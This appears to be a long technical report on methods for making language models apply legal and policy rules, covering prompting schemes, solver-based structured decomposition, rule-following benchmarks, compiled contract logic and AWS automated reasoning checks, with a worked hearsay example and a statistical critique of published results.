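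Servantez and colleagues tested both prompts, and neither had a dependable effect. The one-line prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4 but lowered GPT-3.5's average score by 19 points. GPT-3.5 dropped from 87.0% to 42.6% on the J.Crew rule. The syllogism prompt raised GPT-4's score from 87.1% to 94.2% on diversity jurisdiction but lowered it from 84% to 78% on personal jurisdiction. One likely reason is that naming a way of reasoning doesn't specify what to do under each heading. Current models might respond differently, but anyone using such a prompt should first compare it with the bare rule.

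### Arthur's remark under two schemes

Arthur told Bill that he thought Mary robbed the bank. This remark is not hearsay, because the party offers it only to prove that Arthur knew English. *LegalBench* has 20 items of this type, in which a party introduces an out-of-court statement for some purpose other than proving it true. The table shows what a correct answer might look like under two of the schemes.

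| Part of the answer | Issue, rule, application, conclusion | Chain of Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party introduces to prove the truth of what it asserts. | A: there is a statement. B: someone made it out of court. C: a party introduces it to prove the truth of what it asserts. Expression: A and B and C. |
| Application | Arthur spoke to Bill out of court, but the party only wants to show that he could speak English. The remark shows this whether or not Mary robbed the bank. | A: Arthur told Bill something, so true. B: he was talking to Bill, not testifying, so true. C: the party is not trying to prove that Mary robbed the bank, so false. |
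| Conclusion | The remark is not hearsay. | "True and true and false" is false, so the remark is not hearsay. |

Both answers are good, and the left-hand one is easier to read. The difference matters more when the model makes a mistake. In Chain of Logic, the model has to turn C into a question about this case. The question should be whether the party introduces the remark to prove that Mary robbed the bank. If it is instead whether the party introduces the remark to prove that Arthur knew English, the answer is "true" and the verdict becomes "hearsay". The predicate ProvesTruth(s, l) allowed the same confusion in the formula for hearsay. A reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the question with C.

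In the prose answer, the same mistake might appear as "the party offers the remark to prove a disputed fact", which sounds reasonable and is easy to miss. The prose format also lets the model skip a condition or reach a conclusion that contradicts its own application of the rule. But a prose answer doesn't force the model to reword the condition, the step that causes the mistake here. The user can avoid the problem in Chain of Logic by supplying the question, for example "Would the remark help the party just as much if Mary had robbed nobody?"

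### Set questions and written policies

Attentive Reasoning Queries, a method that the developers of a framework for customer service agents introduced in 2025, relies entirely on such questions. The developer writes a fixed list of questions, and the model must answer them in a set format before it acts. Some of the questions repeat important instructions just before the model needs them. For hearsay, the developer could ask what the statement claims, what the party wants to prove, and whether the statement would still help if the claim were false. A reviewer then knows which questions the model will answer and can compare the answers across hundreds of cases, which isn't possible when the model chooses its own questions.

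Sadowski and Chudziak tried something similar in 2025 as a comparison for their solver. They gave each model the full set of predicate definitions and had it find the items, judge the predicates and state the verdict in a single response. Compared with few-shot prompting, this raised the F1 score on hearsay for o1 (0.714 to 0.835), o3-mini (0.740 to 0.784) and GPT-4o mini (0.699 to 0.727). It lowered the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.782 to 0.750), DeepSeek V3 (0.744 to 0.723) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.734 to 0.648). Newer models may handle such careful definitions better.

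Other systems apply a whole written policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models for classifying content. The developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. The developer can therefore change the policy without retraining the model. A reviewer can read the reasoning, but unless the policy sets a format for it, the model may leave out a condition.

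The wording of the rule can matter a great deal. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, put a written hearsay rule in the prompt and revised it twice. The first version gave the three-part definition, four common kinds of evidence that are not hearsay, and a procedure for deciding. With this version, models were too quick to classify statements about a speaker's state of mind or knowledge as not hearsay. The second version therefore added that such statements are still hearsay and that "not for truth" is a narrow category. The third version distinguished using a statement as an act from using it as a report. Arthur's remark is an act under this distinction, because speaking English proves that he can speak it.

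The table gives the number of correct verdicts on the 14 test items of Arthur's type.

| Model | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 7 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11 | 4 | 12 |

The second version fixed the problem it was meant to fix, raising Opus 4.6's score on ordinary hearsay from 14 out of 19 to 18. But it also made the models call many harmless statements hearsay. On all 64 test items, average accuracy was 80.7% with no written rule and 83.9%, 84.9% and 92.2% with the three versions. The last figure is probably too high, because Zha and colleagues used errors on the test items to revise the rule. The sharp drop in the middle column is more convincing, because nobody was trying to cause it.

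Adding a written rule can also make a model less accurate. In the main experiment by Zha and colleagues at SF Express, a Chinese logistics company, models decided appeals over who was liable for damaged parcels. Adding a first draft of the company's rules, which a model had extracted from auditors' records, lowered accuracy on 139 cases from 82.7% to 74.1% for Opus 4.6 and from 84.2% to 77.0% for Haiku 4.5, but raised it from 50.4% to 73.2% for Kimi K2.5. Approving every appeal would have scored 77.0%. Zha and colleagues' explanation is that strong models defer to a written rule even when their own judgment is better. That fits the figures, but it also means that the draft rules were poor. The law supplies the hearsay rule, so a user has less freedom to drop it when it lowers accuracy and more reason to rewrite the explanation of the rule.

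### Rules that depend on other rules

So far the model has had one rule, or a policy it could read in one pass, but tax law and insurance policies often require a chain in which the conclusion of one rule is a condition of the next. Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *Symbolic Working Memory Enhances Language Models for Complex Rule Application*, found that models were good at applying a single rule but much worse over several steps, especially when the rules appeared out of order. They attributed this to the difficulty of identifying which rule applies at each step and which facts support it.

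Selection-Inference, which Antonia Creswell and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, splits each reasoning step into two prompts. The first has the model select the statements it needs for the next inference. The second gives it only those statements and has it write one new conclusion, which is added to the facts available for the next step. A reviewer can therefore check each inference against a few sentences. The method's weak point is selection, because if the model overlooks an exception, the verdict can be wrong even if every later inference is valid.

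Wang and colleagues use a program to help select the rules. A memory outside the model stores the rules and facts both in ordinary language and as symbols. At each step, the program matches the symbols to find a rule whose conditions the stored facts meet, and the model then applies that rule and adds the result to the memory. The reviewer gets a log of the rule and facts used at each step. This method falls between prompting and using a solver, because the model still draws each conclusion.

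SymbCoT (symbolic chain of thought), a 2024 method, has the language model do every step itself. The model translates the text into logical notation, plans a proof, carries it out and then checks both the translation and the proof. For Arthur's remark, it would write "the party offers this statement to prove that Mary robbed the bank" as a formula and mark it false. The notation is more exact than prose, and a reviewer who can read it will find mistakes more easily. But the model can still break the rules of logic while manipulating the symbols, and its final check can repeat an earlier mistake.

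All three methods predate 2025, and their tests relied heavily on logic puzzles, so their scores are weak evidence of current models' performance. The methods are now mainly useful as designs for keeping a long chain of rules readable.

### How well models follow written rules

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) is an early test with real rules. It has 816 problems and 95 rules covering American Airlines baggage fees, NBA trades, and US income tax. It measures how many of the relevant rules each response used, how many it applied correctly, and whether the final answer was right.

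These results are dated, but they show how small errors add up. On the easiest airline problems, with one solved example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 87% of the relevant rules on average and correctly applied 96% of the rules it used. It got the final fee right in only 29% of cases, since one missing or misapplied charge makes the total wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, solving 63% of the easiest problems and 46% of the hardest.

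Without an example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 36% of the medium-difficulty basketball trade problems but used only 25% of the relevant rules on average. If every correct answer had used all the relevant rules, that average would have been at least 36%. Some correct answers must therefore have left rules out, assuming GPT-4o was reasonably accurate in judging which rules each response used.

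*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap directly. In one example, an insurance-style claim misses a deadline, but a valid waiver excuses the delay. The claim also falls outside the coverage. One response rejects it because of the deadline, and another recognises the waiver and rejects it for lack of coverage. Both verdicts are right, but the first response applies the rules wrongly. The benchmark covers policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. A model extracts the assertions in each response, and a program checks whether they include the necessary rules, judgments and evidence and combine them properly.

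Across six open models, an average of 40.2% of correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. The rate ranged from 24.8% for the best model, Qwen3.5 27B, to 76.7% for the worst, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because when people reviewed 360 responses, the automatic check had marked as complete only 78.5% of those they judged complete. An explanation can also be marked incomplete even though everything it states is true, because the check requires every ground in the reference answer, including those not needed to reach the verdict.

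Most of these failures involved missing or wrong judgments about individual conditions, or rules and evidence that did not support those judgments. When Zhao and colleagues ignored errors in combining the conditions, the average failure rate fell only from 40.2% to 35.7%. The models were reasoning freely, so these results favor a format that requires a line for every condition. Asking another model to spot the gaps works poorly. The best of seventeen existing evaluators ranked a complete explanation above an incomplete one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

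Newer tests with stronger models make the rules harder to find and the facts harder to gather. In *RuleTrek*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a folder of rule documents and case files, with tools for searching the files and running code. The 240 cases come from six areas, including tax, procurement and database software, and each involves about nine connected rules on average. The models received graded scores, which are not the percentage of cases solved. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest score, 55.29%, when the models had to find and apply the rules themselves. It scored 60.43% when given the correct rules.

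Finding the rules was therefore a fairly small part of the difficulty. Even when given the right rules, models struggled to gather the facts from several files and work through the conditions. The difficulty also varied greatly by subject. With the rules supplied, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86% on tax and 25% on database software, although the two areas have rule sets of similar size and depth. Yuan and colleagues tested no Claude models and left out GPT-6 Astra, which they used to generate the cases, so today's best score may be higher.

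Models still struggle with exceptions. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested models with a set of 200 complex rules and found consistently low scores where an exception decided whether a rule applied. The tests switched off the models' reasoning modes where possible, so the scores probably understate what the models can do with reasoning on. The paper also found that models had more trouble with keeping track of rules across dependent steps than with formatting or invented facts. The RuleWorld questions from *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) can be used to test that separately, since they are divided into problems that need one rule, several rules side by side, or several rules in sequence, with 77,700 in the last group.

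A hearsay item is much easier than most of these tasks. The rule is short, all the facts fit in two lines, and Opus 4.6 got 82.8% of Zha and colleagues' items right without seeing the rule. The low scores on long rule sets are a reason to break a large policy into small decisions before choosing a prompt for each.

### Choosing a scheme

For one stable rule and many short texts, a fixed list of questions is probably the best starting point, because the same questions can be reused for every text and the answers are easy to compare. Chain of Logic is better when the rule changes from case to case, since one solved example can serve for all the rules. Its logical expression is most useful for rules that mix "and" with "or". The core definition of hearsay uses only "and", so most of the benefit there would have to come from the separate questions.

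The issue, rule, application and conclusion format suits a reader who wants a short memo and will judge the argument as a whole. It works poorly for auditing hundreds of decisions, because a missing condition is hard to notice in prose. If the rules form a chain, it is better to select rules and draw inferences in separate steps, as Selection-Inference does. A policy-reading classifier may suit a long policy that changes often, preferably if it is instructed to answer each relevant condition separately. The reversals among Liao and colleagues' 57 rules are a reason to check some of the classifier's verdicts against those it gives when given one rule at a time.

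Whichever scheme they choose, users should compare it with a prompt that contains only the rule, the facts and the question. This prompt did better than most of the elaborate ones in Servantez and colleagues' experiment. Users should also rerun the same test items after every change to the wording and look at each type of item separately. In Zha and colleagues' hearsay test, the average score didn't show that performance had collapsed on items like Arthur's.

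If the model's output lists every condition as true or false, the user can work out the verdict from the list and reject any response whose stated verdict contradicts it. A few lines of code can do this for every case, and then the model no longer needs to state the verdict.

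## Having the model extract facts and a solver apply the rule

Structured decomposition splits the model's work between two prompts and then runs a solver on the result. Any mistake in the verdict must therefore come from the extraction or the rule itself.

### The procedure

Someone first writes a task definition that specifies the kinds of item to look for, the predicates, and the rule. In their 2026 version, Sadowski and Chudziak give each kind of item and each predicate a plain-language description, which goes into the prompts with some background on the subject.

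| Step | Input | Instructions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the items | The text | A description of each kind of item, with cues for spotting it | For each kind, the matching passage (if any), a label such as s, and a reason |
| Judge the predicates | The text and the items | A description of each predicate and the items it relates | For each predicate, the items involved, true or false, and a reason that cites the text |
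| Apply the rule | The predicates marked true | The rule as a formula, with no prompt | The verdict |

For hearsay, the description of a statement covers spoken, written and non-verbal acts intended to assert a fact. The cues include reported speech, documents, and purposeful gestures such as nodding. The software makes the model answer in a fixed format so that a program can read the values without interpreting prose.

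The solver uses only the true and false values. The reasons are for a reviewer, and editing one afterwards would not change the verdict. A reason can affect the verdict only if the model writes it before the value and the value depends on it.

### Martin's nod, step by step

The 2025 paper by Sadowski and Chudziak works through the item about Martin's nod to the officer. The model first finds three items.

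| Item | What the model found | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| l, the disputed issue | Whether Martin punched James | The text introduces it with "the issue of whether" |
| s, the statement | Martin's smile and nod in reply to the officer | A gesture that answers a question can assert a fact |
| a, the claim | Martin punched James | The gesture implies it |

This step requires interpretation. The text mentions the punch only as the disputed issue, and the model has to infer that the nod asserts it. If the model had identified the officer's question as the statement, all the later judgments would have been about the wrong act.

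The model then judges the five predicates in the hearsay formula.

| Predicate | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IsStatement(s) | True | Martin meant the gesture as an answer to a direct question |
| OutOfCourt(s) | True | He made it to an officer at the scene |
| HasAssertion(s, a) | True | By nodding, he asserted that he punched James |
| IntroducedFor(s, l) | True | The evidence addresses the disputed issue |
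| ProvesTruth(s, l) | True | The evidence serves to prove the punch, not something else such as Martin's state of mind |

The solver puts these values into the formula. With "Martin punched James" as the claim a, all the conditions hold, so the verdict is "hearsay". If a party offered the nod only to show that Martin was conscious, a correct extraction would mark ProvesTruth false, and the same formula would give "not hearsay".

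This item hides the flaw that Arthur's remark exposed in ProvesTruth(s, l), because here the claim and the disputed issue are the same.

### Two implementations

In 2025 Sadowski and Chudziak defined the items and predicates in their own layout of JSON, a common text format for structured data. Their program turned the model's answers into a logical expression and checked it with NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing that includes some logic tools. They call this component an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of formulas, often including arithmetic, can all be true together. NLTK's own logic tools are simpler theorem provers and formula checkers, but the difference has no practical effect here because checking whether five conditions are all true needs no arithmetic.

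The 2026 version uses standards from the semantic web, a long-running effort to publish data with formal definitions that any program can read. The task definition became an ontology, which is a formal description of the kinds of thing in a subject and the relations between them. The authors wrote it in OWL, the web standard whose treatment of missing facts came up earlier. An OWL ontology has two parts:

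- The TBox holds the definitions. For hearsay, it defines classes such as Statement and Hearsay and relations such as hasAssertion.
- The ABox holds the facts of one case, such as that the nod is a statement and that it asserts the punch. The model supplies these.

The rule is written in SWRL, a language for if-then rules over an ontology. Pellet, a solver for ontologies (usually called a reasoner), applies the rule. If the nod meets every condition, Pellet adds it to the class Hearsay. The software starts a fresh ontology for each text, so facts from one case cannot affect another.

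The change mostly makes the system easier to maintain and inspect. A lawyer can edit the definitions in Protégé, an ontology editor, without changing the program. Pellet can also detect some contradictions. In the ontology for scientific papers, for example, nothing can be both a method and a task, so the facts would be inconsistent if the model placed an item in both classes.

The ABoxes can also be searched with SPARQL, a query language. After processing the hearsay items, Sadowski and Chudziak used one query to list the statements that the model had judged to have been made out of court, along with what each asserted. A reviewer can therefore audit one predicate across a set of texts, which is often quicker than reading the cases one at a time.

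The authors attribute the reviewable record to separating the steps rather than to OWL, and they don't claim that SPARQL can do anything an ordinary database can't. They also mention importing established medical or financial vocabularies and assigning several labels at once, but they tested neither. For one short rule, JSON and a few lines of code are probably enough, especially if the rule has exceptions, which SWRL handles awkwardly. OWL makes more sense for an organisation that already keeps its vocabulary in OWL.

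### What the solver guarantees

The solver always gives the same answer for the same predicates, so if two runs disagree on a text, the model must have extracted different predicates. Comparing the two lists shows where they differ.

The solver guarantees that the verdict follows from the predicates, but not that the extraction or the formula is correct. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest at one point in their 2026 paper that the solver may correct extraction errors, but elsewhere they say that it cannot compensate for them. The second claim must be right, because the solver has no access to the text and so has nothing to check the model's values against.

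### How extraction errors combine

If a model judges each of the five hearsay predicates correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the solver will classify a true hearsay item as hearsay about 77% of the time (0.95^5), because all five judgments must be correct.

Now take an item that is not hearsay because exactly one predicate is false. It passes only if the model gets the four true predicates right and the false one wrong:

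0.95^4 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

At these rates, the system would find about 32 of the 41 hearsay items in Sadowski and Chudziak's test set and wrongly label about 2 of the 53 others as hearsay, for a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.94. Requiring every condition to hold should therefore make the system more likely to miss hearsay than to label something hearsay wrongly.

Whether errors wrongly pass or wrongly reject items depends on how the rule combines its conditions. If meeting any one of five conditions were enough, an item that met none of them would still pass about 23% of the time, because a single mistake by the model would let it through. The author of a rule can therefore predict from its "and"s and "or"s which kind of error to expect.

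The same calculation shows that the model can reach a correct verdict with some predicates wrong. It would label about 96% of the non-hearsay items correctly, but it would get all five predicates right in only 77% of them, so almost a fifth of its correct "not hearsay" verdicts would include at least one wrong predicate. The 2025 paper claims that its scores capture any wrongly identified item or predicate, but scores based on verdicts miss all of these errors. A correct "hearsay" verdict is more informative, because all five predicates must be true and the model must have marked them all true, although its written reasons could still be wrong.

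In 2025, GPT-4o mini showed the opposite of the predicted pattern. By the counts given earlier, it identified 39 of the 41 hearsay items but also wrongly labeled 31 of the 53 others as hearsay, for a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.56.

Such counts give a rough idea of how a model judged the predicates. Let t be the chance that it marks a true predicate true, and f the chance that it marks a false one true. If each non-hearsay item has one false predicate, then t^5 is the share of hearsay items that pass and t^4 × f is the share of the others that pass. For GPT-4o mini, t is about 0.99 and f is about 0.61. The table gives these estimates for all six models, without complementary predicates.

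| Model | True predicates marked true | False predicates marked true |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92% | 16% |
| o1 | 98% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly 100% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 83% |

Under these assumptions, GPT-4o mini accepted nearly every true predicate but also most of the false ones. The other models also accepted predicates too readily, to varying degrees, except o3-mini, whose precision was higher than its recall, as the simple calculation predicts. An overall accuracy of 95% per predicate would hide this difference, because most predicates in the test are true and a model that accepts nearly everything gets those right.

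These estimates are rough. Some items fail several conditions at once, such as the man who opens his umbrella and asserts nothing. A model has to accept several false predicates to label such an item hearsay, so the real rates of false acceptance may be higher than the table shows. The errors may also not be independent. If an item looks like hearsay overall, a model might mark all five predicates to match that verdict, and the written record would look the same as if the verdict had followed from the predicates.

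The formula may also cause some of the errors. A model that reads ProvesTruth(s, l) literally will mark it true of Arthur's remark, and the result counts as a false alarm. It's impossible to tell from the published scores whether an error comes from poor judgment or a poorly defined predicate, because neither paper compares the model's predicate values with an expert's. Anyone using the method can make this comparison on a few dozen texts, preferably counting mistakes on true and false predicates separately, since the two kinds have opposite effects on the verdict.

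### Systems that write the logic for each problem

Structured decomposition applies the same formula to every text. Several well-known systems from 2023 instead had the model write new logic for each problem. In *Logic-LM*, the model translates the problem and the question into a symbolic language suited to the task, and a solver derives the answer. An interpreter, which can be a model or a simple program, then puts the answer back into words. *LINC* combines a model with a prover for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". Faithful Chain-of-Thought, by Qing Lyu and colleagues, has the model write its reasoning partly as code, which a program runs to get the answer.

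NL2FOL, a 2024 system by Abhinav Lalwani and colleagues, is closer to structured decomposition. The model separates the claims in a text, finds the entities, and identifies their relations and properties. It then writes a formula and adds background knowledge that the text leaves unstated. An SMT solver tests the formula, and a final component explains any counterexample in ordinary language. Sadowski and Chudziak adopted this step-by-step approach but fixed the formula in advance.

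*Logic-LM* describes its reasoning as faithful provided the model formulated the problem correctly. Structured decomposition needs a similar condition, but its model can get only the items and values wrong. A model that writes the logic can also choose the wrong predicates, leave out a condition, or confuse "and" with "or". It might include the purpose of the evidence when it formalises Martin's nod and omit it for Arthur's remark. Both derivations could be valid even though they applied different rules, and a reviewer would notice only by reading the new formula for each text. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) reports that the choice of formal language also affects the results, as does the choice of model.

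Having the model write new logic makes sense when the text supplies its own rules, as a logic puzzle does. *LINC*, which works this way, made mistakes that differed greatly in type and frequency from those of chain-of-thought prompting, so a user could run both methods and have a person review the cases where they disagree.

### Fixed rules at a larger scale

Experts can also write much larger rules by hand. In *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), legal experts turned China's law on traffic accident crimes into a graph of ANDs and ORs over 19 elements, such as how many people died, whether the driver fled, and whether the driver had been drinking. The model extracts these elements from the case description, and the graph selects one of three sentencing ranges. Most of the elements are ordinary facts, so the model needs little legal knowledge to identify them.

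With this system, GPT-4o chose the correct range in 92.2% of cases, compared with 81.4% when it had the law in its prompt and answered directly. The 81.4% is a weak baseline, because 2,468 of the 3,000 cases fell into the lowest range and a program that always chose that range would have scored 82.3%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored about 92% both with the system and when answering directly.

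A collection of rules can be too large to apply in full to every text. Chien and Chang therefore search for possibly relevant provisions of Taiwan's property crime law, have a model filter them, and apply the logic to what remains. This saves work, but the logic cannot select a provision that the search missed or the model filtered out.

### Compiling a rule once

Writing every rule by hand is too slow for a company with hundreds of contracts. Instead, the model can translate each contract once, and a person can check the translation before it is reused for every case. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes such a system for billing and insurance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet translates the clauses that involve calculations or conditions into a graph, and another component tests the graph on invented cases. A legal engineer then compares the graph's behaviour with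 the contract.

When a shipment or claim comes in, a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, selects the relevant clause and passes the facts to a program that executes the graph. The program records which condition or price bracket matched and shows each part of the calculation. If a required fact is missing, the program returns an error naming it. This is safer than Sadowski and Chudziak's system, which labels an item "not hearsay" when a predicate is missing.

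Compiling a contract can also expose ambiguous drafting. A sample contract sets one rate for shipments of up to 0.5 ton and another for shipments between 0.5 and 0.75 ton. A shipment of exactly 0.5 ton fits both. The program rejects overlapping brackets, so somebody has to choose a rate before the contract goes into use. A model that reread the contract for each invoice could apply different rates to shipments of that weight.

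The system gave the right answer for 398 of 400 synthetic events under four contracts, or 99.5%, while the best model working directly from the contracts got 82.8% right. Both mistakes came from GPT-5 mini, which once selected the wrong clause and once passed on incomplete facts. The test probably overstates the system's accuracy somewhat, because the events contained no malformed inputs and the contracts mostly concerned numbers and dates. Sójka and Kowalczyk acknowledge that the system does not support open-textured standards such as "reasonable care", or rules with defaults and overriding exceptions. Their company has used it for more than a year, on over 150 agreements and about 1,000 billing events a month.

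A model that misreads one hearsay item gets one verdict wrong, but a mistake in a compiled clause affects every transaction that uses the clause until someone corrects it. That mistake is at least consistent, and a person can inspect the clause that contains it. Sójka and Kowalczyk argue that high-volume adjudication should run without human supervision, but they require a person to review each compiled contract before any cases arrive.

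*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) applies the same idea to policies for AI systems, such as when a customer service conversation should go to a human. Its compiler starts with a program that asks the whole policy as a single yes/no question. Strong models examine the cases the program gets wrong and trace each failure to a badly worded predicate or to the code that combines the answers. They revise the program and generate new cases where it is likely to depart from the policy. Another strong model labels these cases, and the cycle repeats. The finished program is Python code that calls small, cheap models to judge the predicates.

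Because the logic is ordinary code, it can count events exactly, ask a question only when an earlier answer makes it relevant, or repeat a question for each part of a long text. SWRL rules like those Sadowski and Chudziak used can't easily do all this. But nothing proves that the program matches the policy. The strong model's labels guide the revisions, so its systematic misreadings could end up in the program. Mazza and Levi limit this risk by using a small set of human-labelled cases to choose the final version.

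Mazza and Levi's design also makes it harder for a model to decide the verdict first and fit the predicates to it, because each small model receives one question and the relevant text, without the policy. In Sadowski and Chudziak's system, the model sees all the hearsay predicates together and could easily recognise what they are for. However, Mazza and Levi's small models return only a label, so a reviewer can see which answer decided the case but not the reason for that answer.

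### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a service that uses logic to check a model's answers. AWS describes it in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* A customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and the service extracts formal rules and a list of variables. It also produces a report that links each rule and variable to the statements in the document that support it. The customer reviews the rules and tests them on sample questions before using them.

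The rules stay fixed after the customer approves them, but each time a chatbot answers a question about leave, models have to translate the exchange into logic. AWS's developer reference page *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation* lists the parts of a translation: premises, claims to check against the premises and rules, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the service implements a method by Bayless and colleagues that translates text into SMT-LIB, a standard input format for SMT solvers.

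The service guarantees less than its marketing implies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that a model's responses follow the customer's rules. According to AWS's documentation, a "valid" result covers only what the variables capture, and accuracy depends on the translation. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The service might find this claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake.

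A hearsay rule with no predicate for the purpose of the evidence would fail in the same way, and the solver would label Arthur's remark hearsay every time. More careful extraction could not fix this, because the rule would not use the missing fact even if the model extracted it. AWS's service also returns its findings without blocking the response, so the customer's software must handle any answer that fails the check or that the service could not confidently translate.

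## Measuring whether the structure improves accuracy

Structured decomposition differs from a few-shot prompt in at least three ways. The model sees definitions of the predicates, it works in separate steps, and a solver derives the verdict. If accuracy rises, any of these could be the reason, so an experiment needs versions of the method that leave some of them out.

### Designing the comparison

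In 2025, Sadowski and Chudziak compared the full method with few-shot prompting, chain of thought, and a version that used the same predicates but no solver. They kept this design in 2026 but changed how the version without a solver worked.

| Condition | What the model does | What gives the verdict | Model calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Sees solved examples and answers | Model | 1 |
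| Chain of thought | Reasons step by step and answers | Model | 1 |
| No solver (2025) | Finds the items, judges the predicates and answers, all in one response | Model | 1 |
| No solver (2026) | Finds the items, judges the predicates, then answers in a further call | Model | 3 |
| Full method | Finds the items, then judges the predicates | Solver | 2 |

The 2025 version without a solver also merges the steps into one response, so if the full method does better, either the solver or the separate steps could be the cause. The 2026 version keeps the steps separate, but it adds a call in which the model can contradict its own findings.

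A cleaner test would save one list of predicate values for each text, apply the rule to that list in code, and ask the model to apply the same rule to the same list. Any difference between the two results would have to come from how the rule was applied. Neither study included a prompt that gives the model the rule and the predicate definitions and asks only for a verdict. Adding this condition would show how much of a gain comes from telling the model more about the rule.

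Every condition should use the same texts, and the experimenter should keep the result for each text as well as the averages. Two methods with similar scores may fail on different texts. Counting the texts that only one method gets right is the best way to judge whether a difference between them is due to chance.

### The 2025 hearsay study

The table gives F1 for the six models in Sadowski and Chudziak's 2025 study. "Plain" is the full method without complementary predicates, and "paired" is the full method with them. The averages in the last row do not appear in the paper.

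| Model | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Full method, plain | Full method, paired | No solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.714 | 0.767 | 0.784 | 0.929 | 0.835 |
| o3-mini | 0.740 | 0.658 | 0.730 | 0.800 | 0.784 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.699 | 0.722 | 0.703 | 0.657 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.734 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.699 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.744 | 0.704 | 0.713 | 0.697 | 0.723 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.750 |
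| Average | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.747 | 0.744 |

The full method was best only for o1 and o3-mini. Llama and DeepSeek did best with few-shot prompting, Claude with chain of thought, and GPT-4o mini with the predicates but no solver. On average, the five methods were within about three points of each other. Without o1, the full method with paired predicates averaged 0.711, below few-shot prompting at 0.740.

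The paper overstates two of its main results. It lists an F1 score of 0.867 for o3-mini, but the precision and recall it reports give 0.800, which cuts the gain over few-shot prompting from 12.7 points to 6.0. The other 29 F1 scores in the table agree with their precision and recall. The paper also reports an "11.2 percentage point" improvement for o1 from using the solver. The score rose from 0.835 to 0.929, which is an increase of 9.4 percentage points, or 11.2% in relative terms.

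Even the 9.4-point difference may not be the right comparison, because the paper does not state whether the version without a solver used plain or paired predicates. If it used paired ones, the solver raised o1's score by 9.4 points. If it used plain ones, the solver lowered o1's score by 5.1 points, to 0.784. With plain predicates, five of the six models scored lower with the solver than without it, and the sixth, Llama, scored only 0.003 higher.

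The test set is also small, at 94 scored items, although the paper mentions 95. For an accuracy of 80%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 94) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 points either way. Most of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

Comparing two methods on the same items can detect smaller differences than this margin suggests. With few-shot prompting, o1 got 74 items right, and with the full method and paired predicates it got 88. The full method made only six mistakes, so few-shot prompting beat it on at most six items. If it did so on all six, the full method won on 20. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so o1's gain over few-shot prompting is probably real.

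The evidence for the solver is weaker. Without it, o1 got 79 items right, nine fewer than with it. The full method might have gained nine correct answers and lost none, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time, or gained 15 and lost six, which would happen about 8% of the time. These percentages also don't account for o1 having the best result of six models, and picking the best result afterwards makes luck a more likely explanation.

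### The 2026 study

In 2026 Sadowski and Chudziak tested eleven models on hearsay, scientific methods and trial eligibility, with 94 test items for each task. The table gives averages in percent, using plain predicates. The last three columns are F1 scores.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hearsay | Scientific methods | Trial eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 78.4 | 85.3 | 69.0 | 75.2 | 73.2 | 81.7 | 70.8 |
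| Chain of thought | 77.6 | 85.7 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 66.0 |
| No solver | 73.6 | 77.7 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 54.6 |
| Full method | 80.0 | 79.4 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 88.9 | 74.5 |

The full method had the highest average F1, 4.6 points above few-shot prompting. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, about one and a half more correct verdicts per 94 items. The two gains differ because precision and recall changed. Few-shot prompting produced too few "yes" answers and missed almost a third of the positive cases. The full method produced more "yes" answers, which caught more of the positive cases but also added false alarms. This change raised F1 more than accuracy because F1 does not count correct "no" answers.

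Whether the change is an improvement depends on the use. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest the method for compliance screening and evidence review, where missing a case is worse than sending a borderline one to a person. Where false alarms are worse, few-shot prompting would be the better choice based on the same results.

The scientific methods task had the clearest gain. F1 rose by 7.3 points over few-shot prompting, and eight of the eleven models improved. GPT-5.2 rose from 72.9% to 93.5%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 75.3% to 94.4%. The predicate definitions may explain much of this gain, because they distinguish applying a method to a task from merely mentioning the two together, a difference that a quick reading can miss.

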